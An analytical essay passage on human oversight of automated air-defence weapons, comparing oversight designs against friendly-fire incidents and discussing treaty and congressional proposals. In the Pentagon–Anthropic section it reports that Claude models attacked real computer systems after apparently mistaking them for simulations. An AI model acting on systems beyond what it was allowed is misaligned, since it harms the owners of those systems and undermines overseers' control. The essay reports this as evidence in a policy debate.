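| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Want a binding protocol |
| Red Cross | Wants binding rules that preserve meaningful human control |
| Switzerland, which presided | Called the compromise a "significant step forward" |

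Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count of supporters. Jurist explains that this count includes states that were only open to negotiating. The exact number hardly matters under a consensus rule, because one firm objection can block an agreement.

The dispute was mainly about legal force rather than air defence. Any treaty will still have to deal with air defence, because the UN's working description of autonomous weapons covers those that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, as Phalanx does in automatic mode. A complete ban on such weapons would take away a warship's last defence, which few navies would accept.

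Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has avoided this problem by asking for two kinds of rule. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and the other would restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration and human supervision. Under these rules, a navy could keep a ship's Phalanx, but it would have to show that the weapon's settings and location were sufficiently restricted and that it was supervised closely enough. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) reported a renewed appeal for bans and restrictions in August, and that month the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what a binding instrument should include. After the November conference, the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

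The American position on defence is easier to find in the directive than in the conference documents. The directive exempts supervised defence against fast or massed attacks from the senior review. The Red Cross would permit something similar, and differs from the United States mainly over whether the limits should be law. It wants a treaty because a state can drop a limit that is only policy in the middle of a war. Some governments probably do not want a treaty for the same reason.

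### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the argument over who sets the limits became a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which was using the company's model Claude. Anthropic wanted to keep its restrictions on using the model for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. After talks broke down, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued in March.

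Both sides had a reasonable point. An elected government should not need a supplier's permission for a lawful military operation, and relying on a supplier that can refuse during a war is a weakness. But requiring only that an operation be lawful restricts little, because no American statute or treaty generally forbids autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. Anthropic objected to such weapons mainly on the grounds that today's models are not reliable enough for them. The company later disclosed that Claude models had attacked real computer systems, apparently mistaking them for simulated ones, which gives this objection some support.

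The dispute has little direct relevance to Patriot or Aegis, since there is no public evidence that Claude fires either of them. It also depended on the ambiguous term "fully autonomous". If the term means that no person can watch the weapon and correct it in time, the restriction usually doesn't cover a supervised Patriot battery, but it might cover a Phalanx that empties its magazine in twenty seconds, even with a sailor watching. A contract that uses the term needs to state how much time the supervisor must have.

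### Certification before the contract

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argued in April 2026 that Congress should set the limits instead. The first of its two proposals would require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive this minimum if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

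The evidence for a five-second minimum delay is weak. ARI cites research suggesting that people need at least three seconds to form a basic picture of a situation and gain little after about seven. One of the two studies it relies on tested drivers of automated cars in a laboratory. A driver can see the road, while an air defence crew may have to call another unit to learn what is in the sky. ARI also argues that operators with ten seconds or less cannot properly question a recommendation, which makes five seconds an odd minimum. It presents the delay as a first condition for oversight, not a guarantee.

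The exemption is unavoidable, because the missile that flew at *Missouri* in 1991 would have crossed the last mile, where Phalanx engages, in five or six seconds. But ARI's main evidence that supervision fails comes from Patriot, and defence against ballistic missiles is the obvious candidate for an exemption. The rule would therefore have the most effect on weapons with fewer recorded accidents, such as drones that search for ground targets.

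ARI's other proposal would require AI systems to be certified before the Pentagon awards a contract. Makers would have to meet standards for robustness, human oversight, verification, explainability and privacy. Each system would come with a model card, a document describing the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which testers had validated the system, its known failures, and the uses for which it is unsuitable.

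The directive already requires much of the testing. ARI's proposal would add the force of law, an earlier deadline, and a record that both operators and Congress could consult. The record is the best part. ARI reasons that most of what determines whether people can supervise a weapon is already fixed once the forces have it, and the history of Patriot supports this. The Army had evidence of misclassification for years, but that evidence never reached the people who needed it most.

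The requirement to certify before a contract is more doubtful. It suits software that already exists, but a new interceptor may have no trained model to test until the contract has paid for one. A certificate also describes the system only as it was on the day of the test, and Lockheed Martin can now prepare new weights for Aegis radars within hours. Unless Congress required a new card for each substantial update, crews would soon be relying on a description of software they no longer had.

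Congress has begun to act, though not necessarily on ARI's plan. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a committee vote in the summer, an early step towards a law.

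## Oversight designs and the incidents each would have prevented

A law can require a human decision before a weapon fires, but that decision has to be made after radar detects the threat and while a shot can still stop it. For a sea-skimming missile, the time available depends mostly on the curve of the Earth, which hides the missile from radar until it is close.

### How long a crew has

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a low missile stays hidden until it comes over the horizon. In ordinary air, a radar can detect an object up to about 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres away, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the object in metres. A radar with its antenna 15 metres up can therefore detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 25 km away. The missile covers that distance in 84 seconds at 300 metres a second, slightly slower than sound, and in 28 seconds at 900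 metres a second.

The crew can spend only part of that time deciding. Suppose the ship's own missile averages 1,000 metres a second and has to hit the attacker at least 5 km away. The crew must then launch within 62 seconds of the slower missile's appearance, or within 17 seconds of the faster one's. If the radar and software take eight seconds to build a stable track, the crew has about 54 seconds to decide against the slower missile and nine against the faster one. Only the slower missile leaves enough time to judge the first shot and fire again, and reserving that time would take another 13 seconds off the 54, if judging takes five seconds.

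The table compares these allowances with four checks. The times for the checks are rough assumptions.

| Check | Time needed | Missile at 300 m/s (54 seconds) | Missile at 900 m/s (9 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the track's speed and height | 5 seconds | Fits | Fits |
| Read the height twice to see whether it is climbing | 10–15 seconds | Fits | Too slow |
| Ask a nearby unit and hear the answer | 20–30 seconds | Fits | Too slow |
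| Get permission from a distant headquarters | A minute or more | Too slow | Too slow |

A crew facing the faster missile has time for little more than a glance at the numbers, which is the best argument for automatic fire. But most of the aircraft that crews have shot down by mistake were flying much higher and slower than these missiles. A jet at 2,000 feet comes over the same horizon at about 118 km, and at 300 knots, the speed of the jet that *Gettysburg* destroyed, it would take nearly 13 minutes to reach the ship. The cruiser's crew fired about a minute after detecting the track. They were probably short of time because they had reduced their radar coverage and believed the track was a missile, not because of the horizon.

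A crew can also use the horizon as a check. An object that the radar picks up 100 km away is flying far too high to be skimming the sea at that moment, though it might dive later.

### What a reviewer adds

Even when there is enough time for a check, it may not catch many mistakes. If Patriot's software in 2003 mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it raised about 4.1 false alarms, compared with nine real missiles. The table shows how three reviewers would handle those alarms if each also wrongly rejected 5% of the real missiles.

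| Share of false alarms the reviewer rejects | False alarms that still lead to a shot | Real missiles let through | The check does more harm than good if a missed missile is worse than a mistaken shot by more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4 | 0.45 | 8.2 times |
| 20% | 3.3 | 0.45 | 1.8 times |
| 5% | 3.9 | 0.45 | 0.5 times |

A reviewer who rejects 90% of false alarms prevents 3.7 mistaken shots on average but lets through about half a real missile. One who rejects 20% lets through just as many missiles but prevents fewer than one mistaken shot. The reviewer in the last row rejects real and false alarms equally often, which is no better than guessing. That check is worse than no check unless a mistaken shot does at least twice as much harm as a missed missile.

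Skitka's students followed 65% of their computer's wrong instructions, so a reviewer like them would let through 2.7 of the 4.1 false alarms. The crew that fired on the Tornado was closer to guessing, because it had almost no evidence besides the display that raised the alarm.

The factor of 8.2 is also a reason not to require a human check everywhere. One Iraqi Scud killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran in 1991, 14 times as many people as died in the Tornado. If every missed missile did that much damage, even the best reviewer in the table would cause more deaths than it prevented. Most missiles that get through hit nothing so crowded, so whether a human check saves lives depends on what the battery is defending.

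The US military has long required "positive human control" over systems like Patriot. Hawley writes that nobody ever defined the phrase clearly and that it had little effect on how the Army developed or operated these systems. Officials would confidently say they met the requirement when they had little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". Such an operator, untrained in when to doubt the system, can do no better than a reviewer who guesses.

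### Approval, and limits on automatic fire

Requiring a person's approval before each shot prevents shots that nobody wanted. On the usual account of the *El Paso* accident, the crew wanted to hit a drone once, but the gun then fired again at the wreckage. It would not have done so if it had needed a second order. This rule does not help when the person approving believes a false target label, which is why Kahn and colleagues conclude that a human in the loop cannot prevent every error.

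This rule works worst in a mass attack. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs five seconds for each, eight will arrive before anyone has approved a shot at them. Hawley accepts a high level of automation for such attacks. The Defense Science Board, in a passage that Hawley quotes, wanted Patriot to move towards "more of a 'man-in-the-loop' philosophy". The two positions are compatible because the Board was reviewing a war in which nine missiles arrived in thirty days, while Hawley had in mind dozens arriving together.

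Commanders can also allow automatic fire within limits. The Cove, an Australian Army professional training website, explains how a crew might do this with NASAMS, a missile system that Australia was introducing. The crew could approve each shot at aircraft when there is a lot of information to sort through, but let the system fire by itself at cruise missiles, which may give less warning.

Restricting automatic mode to certain types of threat works only if the system labels tracks correctly. The Patriot batteries near Karbala were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the false track that led to Nathan White's death was labelled as one. A time limit on automatic mode would probably not have saved him either, because commanders expected missile attacks and had good reason to renew the permission.

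Limits by area are much stronger for guns. USS *Missouri* was about 270 metres long, so from two and a half miles away she took up at most four degrees of *Jarrett*'s horizon. Blocking that arc and five degrees on either side would have ruled out 14 degrees, about 4% of the horizon. The gun could not then have hit *Missouri*, however it classified the chaff. A blocked arc around *Iwo Jima* would also have protected her from *El Paso*'s gun.

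However, a missile could come in through the blocked arc. Ships also turn hard during an attack, so software would have to keep moving the arc, and an error in the other ship's position could leave that ship exposed. Blocking the arc still seems worthwhile when ships sail a few miles apart.

The Cove article suggests that in automatic mode, Aegis and the Tor might have identified Iran Air 655 and Flight 752 as friendly. This confuses automatic identification with automatic fire, which are separate functions on Aegis, and the article offers no evidence that either system would have labelled an airliner friendly. Its more useful advice is to keep a human check in every mode and match the speed of the response to the threat.

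### Displays that state what a command will do

The officer near Karbala ordered "ready" without intending to fire. Before anyone carried out the order, a display could have warned the crew that taking the launchers off standby would immediately send a missile towards a particular track. The designers could go further and add an interlock that keeps the launchers on standby until someone has either switched to semi-automatic mode or confirmed the target.

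An interlock delays the response to a real attack by a second or two, and officers as sure of the threat as those near Karbala might have confirmed the launch anyway.

Warnings lose their effect if they appear too often. The students in Skitka's experiment did no better when the word "Verify" appeared beside every instruction, and an operator aboard USS *Stark* switched off an alarm because it sounded constantly. A warning about a command should therefore appear only when the command will do something it does not usually do.

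Two other additions would help crews more often. The first is an IFF display that distinguishes an aircraft that has not replied from equipment that is not working. The watch aboard *Gettysburg* did not know that their IFF had failed. The second is the climb-or-descend indicator that Admiral Crowe wanted after the loss of Flight 655. This indicator might also have helped the operator near Tehran.

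*Machine Failing* reports that Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the main contractor for Aegis, asked for something like that indicator in the mid-1970s, years before *Vincennes* sailed. Jaffe, who had served on ships with earlier systems during the Vietnam War, wanted the display to show how fast a track's altitude was changing. He recalled "literally screaming at my boss" about the request, but he lost the argument.

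No display could have corrected the Tornado's false label, because the error came from the criteria behind the symbol.

### A second sensor

Requiring a second sensor to agree before a weapon fires can remove nearly all false alarms if the two sensors fail for different reasons. If the second sensor shows the same false missile by chance once in 100 times, the 4.1 false alarms fall to 0.04. But if half of all false alarms have a cause that affects both sensors, such as interference on a shared frequency, about 2.1 remain. If the second sensor also misses one real missile in ten, requiring agreement lets through an average of 0.9 of the nine real missiles.

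The two Patriot batteries near Karbala had the same kind of radar, so a different kind of sensor would have been a better check. An infrared camera can detect an aircraft's hot engines, while chaff gives off very little heat. A gun that required a heat source might not have fired at the chaff cloud near *Jarrett*, but that requirement would not have stopped it from firing at a burning drone.

The Cove recommends layering different sensors and sharing a single air picture, a "single source of truth". These aims partly conflict because a shared picture passes one unit's mistake to everyone else, though it would probably have helped the isolated crew that fired on the Tornado. On the data link near *Vincennes*, ships gave the same track number to different aircraft within minutes. Units that share a picture need to see which sensor supplied each track, so that they don't count one report as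 several.

For Flight 655, the ship's own radar was right. A second radar would have repeated a height that the senior officers were already overlooking.

### Safe corridors

Air defence crews can treat aircraft in an agreed corridor as probably friendly. The strength of this evidence depends mostly on how narrow the corridor is. In his review in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Admiral Crowe noted that air corridors covered more than half of the Persian Gulf. If 95% of airliners keep to the corridors, and an attacker who ignores them would be inside a corridor half the time, then finding an aircraft in a corridor multiplies the odds that it is an airliner by only 1.9. If the corridors covered 5% of the sky, the factor would be 19.

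An attacker can also use a corridor deliberately, as Crowe pointed out, and then the crew can't use it to tell an attacker from an airliner. The corridor was 20 miles wide and the airliner was only three or four miles from its centre, but Rogers thought this suspicious because airliners usually flew closer to the centreline.

The Cove argues that checking the corridor would have identified Flight 752 as a civilian aircraft. But the radar was misaligned by about 105 degrees, so the aircraft would have appeared well away from the corridor, and the check would have made the operator more suspicious. A corridor drawn on his screen might still have exposed the misalignment earlier, if his radar was on while other airliners took off.

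Planners can also route aircraft away from the weapons altogether. The RAF Board thought better planning might have kept the Tornado clear of the Patriot batteries. Keeping White's flight out of the airspace around Karbala would not have stopped the PAC-3s from launching, but they might then have hit nothing. Such routes make flights longer and give pilots less freedom, and an enemy who learns the routes can wait along them.

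Closing the airspace to civilian traffic is the surest version of this design. It would have kept Flight 752 on the ground, and it would have saved Flight 655 if anyone had told the controllers at Bandar Abbas about the gunfight in time. A closure of a few hours strands passengers and loses airlines money, but those losses are small compared with the risk of a shootdown when a country has just fired ballistic missiles and expects retaliation.

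### Stopping a missile in flight

An abort function lets a crew stop a missile after launch, but only if someone learns of the mistake while the missile is still flying. The crews had 38 seconds to find out aboard *Vincennes*, 17 near Tehran and perhaps ten near Karbala, and no one at the controls did in any of these cases. An abort function cannot stop bullets already fired from a Phalanx.

An abort had the best chance of working in the *Gettysburg* case, because controllers on the carrier knew who was on approach. The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Nearly Shot Down a Second Friendly Fighter Jet* relayed a report that the Navy was checking whether someone had shut off the second missile's guidance. According to the same report, the missile passed as little as 100 feet from the jet. Shukla, who worked from the redacted investigation, credits the pilot's manoeuvring for the miss, which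 would mean that nobody aboard the cruiser saved the crew.

A quick abort can also stop an interception that should go ahead. In a June 2017 test, a sailor handling an Aegis ship's data link mistakenly marked the incoming ballistic missile as friendly, and the interceptor destroyed itself, according to CSIS's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test* (2017). The abort function worked as intended, but the target got through. Having interceptors self-destruct when their target is marked friendly would be valuable over a busy carrier group, where a wrong abort may leave time for another shot. There may not be time for one against a fast ballistic missile.

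The software would probably have changed the Tornado's label once the jet's path changed. The crew could have aborted the intercept if that had happened while the Patriot missile was still in the air, but the public findings do not give the missile's flight time.

### Drills, and crews who question the system

In a drill with 100 hostile tracks, a crew that approves every engagement scores 100%, and the instructor cannot tell whether anyone looked at the evidence. If 30 of the tracks are friendly, the same crew scores 70% and shoots down 30 friendly aircraft in the simulation. A Patriot platoon leader quoted by Shukla complained that the Army's unrealistic air battles had too much going on and that "all it trains you to do is just react".

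The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to practise on confusing situations with "unbriefed surprises", but official tests have often left the surprises out. *Machine Failing* reports that in tests of Aegis, threats came only from a predictable area, and crews could tell an attack was about to start when aircraft left that area. When the Army tested new Patriot software around 2006, Hawley saw planners rewrite events to suit soldiers who had not learned enough to cope. He uses the term "hollow test" for an event that meets the requirement to hold a test but teaches people little about the system.

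Drills with false alarms take up training time, and too many might make a crew hesitate over a real missile. Instructors can limit that risk by including simulated attacks in the same exercise and scoring crews on both firing at false alarms and failing to fire at attacks. These drills would help less with guns in automatic mode, where the crew may have no decision to make.

A crew that doubts the system also needs a quick way to check it. Crowe, in the Department of Defense investigation, accepted that nobody in a battle can double-check every report, but he wanted officers to confirm the important ones, especially a report that changes their understanding of the situation just as the captain is about to fire. Aboard *Vincennes*, the first claim that the aircraft was descending came 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to shoot. Reading the height twice would have taken about half that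 time. If Riggs's sources are right, the battery south of Karbala made such a check in 2003, when its officers looked at the flight data and held fire.

Crowe's rule is good because it adds no burden until a report would change the decision. It fails when the available evidence supports the mistake, as the Tornado's flight profile did.

Senior officers also need the habit of questioning. After the *Gettysburg* shootdown, Vice Admiral Wikoff wrote that an accurate assessment of the strike group's risks would have prompted "a questioning attitude", Air Force Times reported. The Navy has since started 15 training initiatives, according to The War Zone, but officials have published too little about them for outsiders to judge whether crews now practise with failed IFF.

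### Hawley's conditions for prudent use

Hawley supports highly automated air defence if the armed forces meet three conditions. Users must accept that the system can be wrong, and must build trust in it through experience, one kind of situation at a time. Operators need real expertise, which comes from hands-on practice with "tough cases" rather than from passing a set of drills. The armed forces must also stop leaving serious evaluation until development is nearly over, when designers can change very little.

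He also wants air defence units to behave like high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work for long periods with few accidents because their people stay alert to small signs of trouble. His examples include nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. The *Gettysburg* shootdown is an awkward case for this idea, since the strike group was built around a carrier. A cruiser's crew evidently does not pick up the habits of a flight deck automatically when the ship has spent most of its time away from the carrier.

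Hawley is not confident that expertise will be enough. He writes that reliable supervision of a complex automated system is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation". If even experts supervise badly, his second condition is weaker, and commanders should rely more on limits that work when nobody is paying attention, such as blocked arcs and empty airspace, and use expertise to catch some of the errors those limits miss.

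The Army's procedures have made training faults harder to fix than equipment faults. Hawley explained in 2007 that a programme manager whose equipment failed a test had to produce a "get well" plan, which an independent evaluator tracked. The same evaluator could tell the training commands about a fault in training, but believed it had no authority to demand a plan from them. Kahn and colleagues suggest that organisations may need to requalify users when a system changes, but this would help only if someone can stop unqualified crews from operating it.

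### Ding's case for earlier feedback from users

Hawley's third condition is also the main theme of *Machine Failing*. Ding argues that "waterfall" development, in which users give feedback late, produces confusing controls and leaves designers unaware of how crews will use a system. Jaffe recalled that his company would send the Navy a specification for Aegis, and the Navy would come back for "one meeting of a few hours".

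When a Scud hit the barracks at Dhahran, the Patriot computer there had been running for so long that a timing error made its tracking inaccurate. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they assumed crews would not leave the computer on for long periods, an assumption the crews could have corrected.

Ding's example of success is Kessel Run, a US Air Force software unit that develops its programs by testing them repeatedly with users. In August 2021 the Air Force used its planning tool to schedule the evacuation of Kabul, which took 2,627 flights. When the tool began to fail under the load, liaison officers told the team what users needed, and the team made several repairs within 12 hours.

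This evidence is encouraging but limited. Ding acknowledges that Kessel Run's success covers a single mission. Errors in a planning tool are also easier to catch than errors in a missile battery. A scheduling error can leave a plane without fuel support, but planners usually have time to notice it. Ding also chose three accidents that followed waterfall development and one success that did not. A researcher would need accident rates for many systems of each kind to compare the two methods.

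His evidence also suggests that earlier feedback alone would not be enough. Jaffe, an experienced user inside the company, spoke up in time, but his boss overruled him. Testers had likewise warned that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. In both cases the information had reached people who could have acted on it. Users need to be consulted earlier, but they also need some power to delay a release, or at least a right to a written answer.

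Frequent updates carry a risk of their own, because each one may make a crew's experience of when to trust the system out of date. The repairs at Kabul took half a day, and a fire-control program that changed that quickly would need a short explanation for operators with every release, including any change to the kinds of tracks it tends to get wrong.

### Eight designs against eight incidents

Combining these designs helps most when they depend on different equipment. If three safeguards each stopped half of all mistaken shots and failed independently, together they would let through one in eight. Aboard *Gettysburg*, IFF, the data link and the shared radar tracks all had faults on the same evening, so a crew could not have counted on them as independent checks.

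In the table, "would" means that the design would have prevented the incident, on the most credible account. "Might" means that the result would have depended on what people did next or on unpublished facts. Every "would" is for a design that works even if nobody notices a mistake: a gun that does not fire without a new order, a blocked firing arc, or closed airspace. None of the designs would certainly have saved the Tornado or White's jet.

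The table omits *Stark* because its crew failed to fire, and requiring more approvals would only have slowed them further. It omits Lohatla because a broken pin caused the accident, and the three F-15Es over Kuwait because the public record does not explain the misidentification. It also omits the F-16 lost on 4 December 2026, which was still under investigation according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026).

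| Design | RAF Tornado | US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | *Jarrett* | *El Paso* | *Yugiri* | Iran Air 655 | Flight 752 | *Gettysburg* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding fire unless approved | No | Might | Might | Would | No | No | No | No |
| Automatic fire limited by threat, area and time | No | No | Would | Would | Might | No | No | No |
| Displays that show a command's effect, a track's climb or a failed sensor | No | Might | No | No | Might | Might | Might | Might |
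| Independent second sensor | Might | Might | Might | No | Might | No | Might | Might |
| Safe corridors or closed airspace | Might | Might | No | No | No | Would | Would | Might |
| Abort in flight | Might | No | No | No | No | No | No | Might |
| Drills with false alarms | Might | Might | No | No | No | Might | Might | Might |
| Crews able to question the system | Might | Might | No | No | No | Might | Might | Might |
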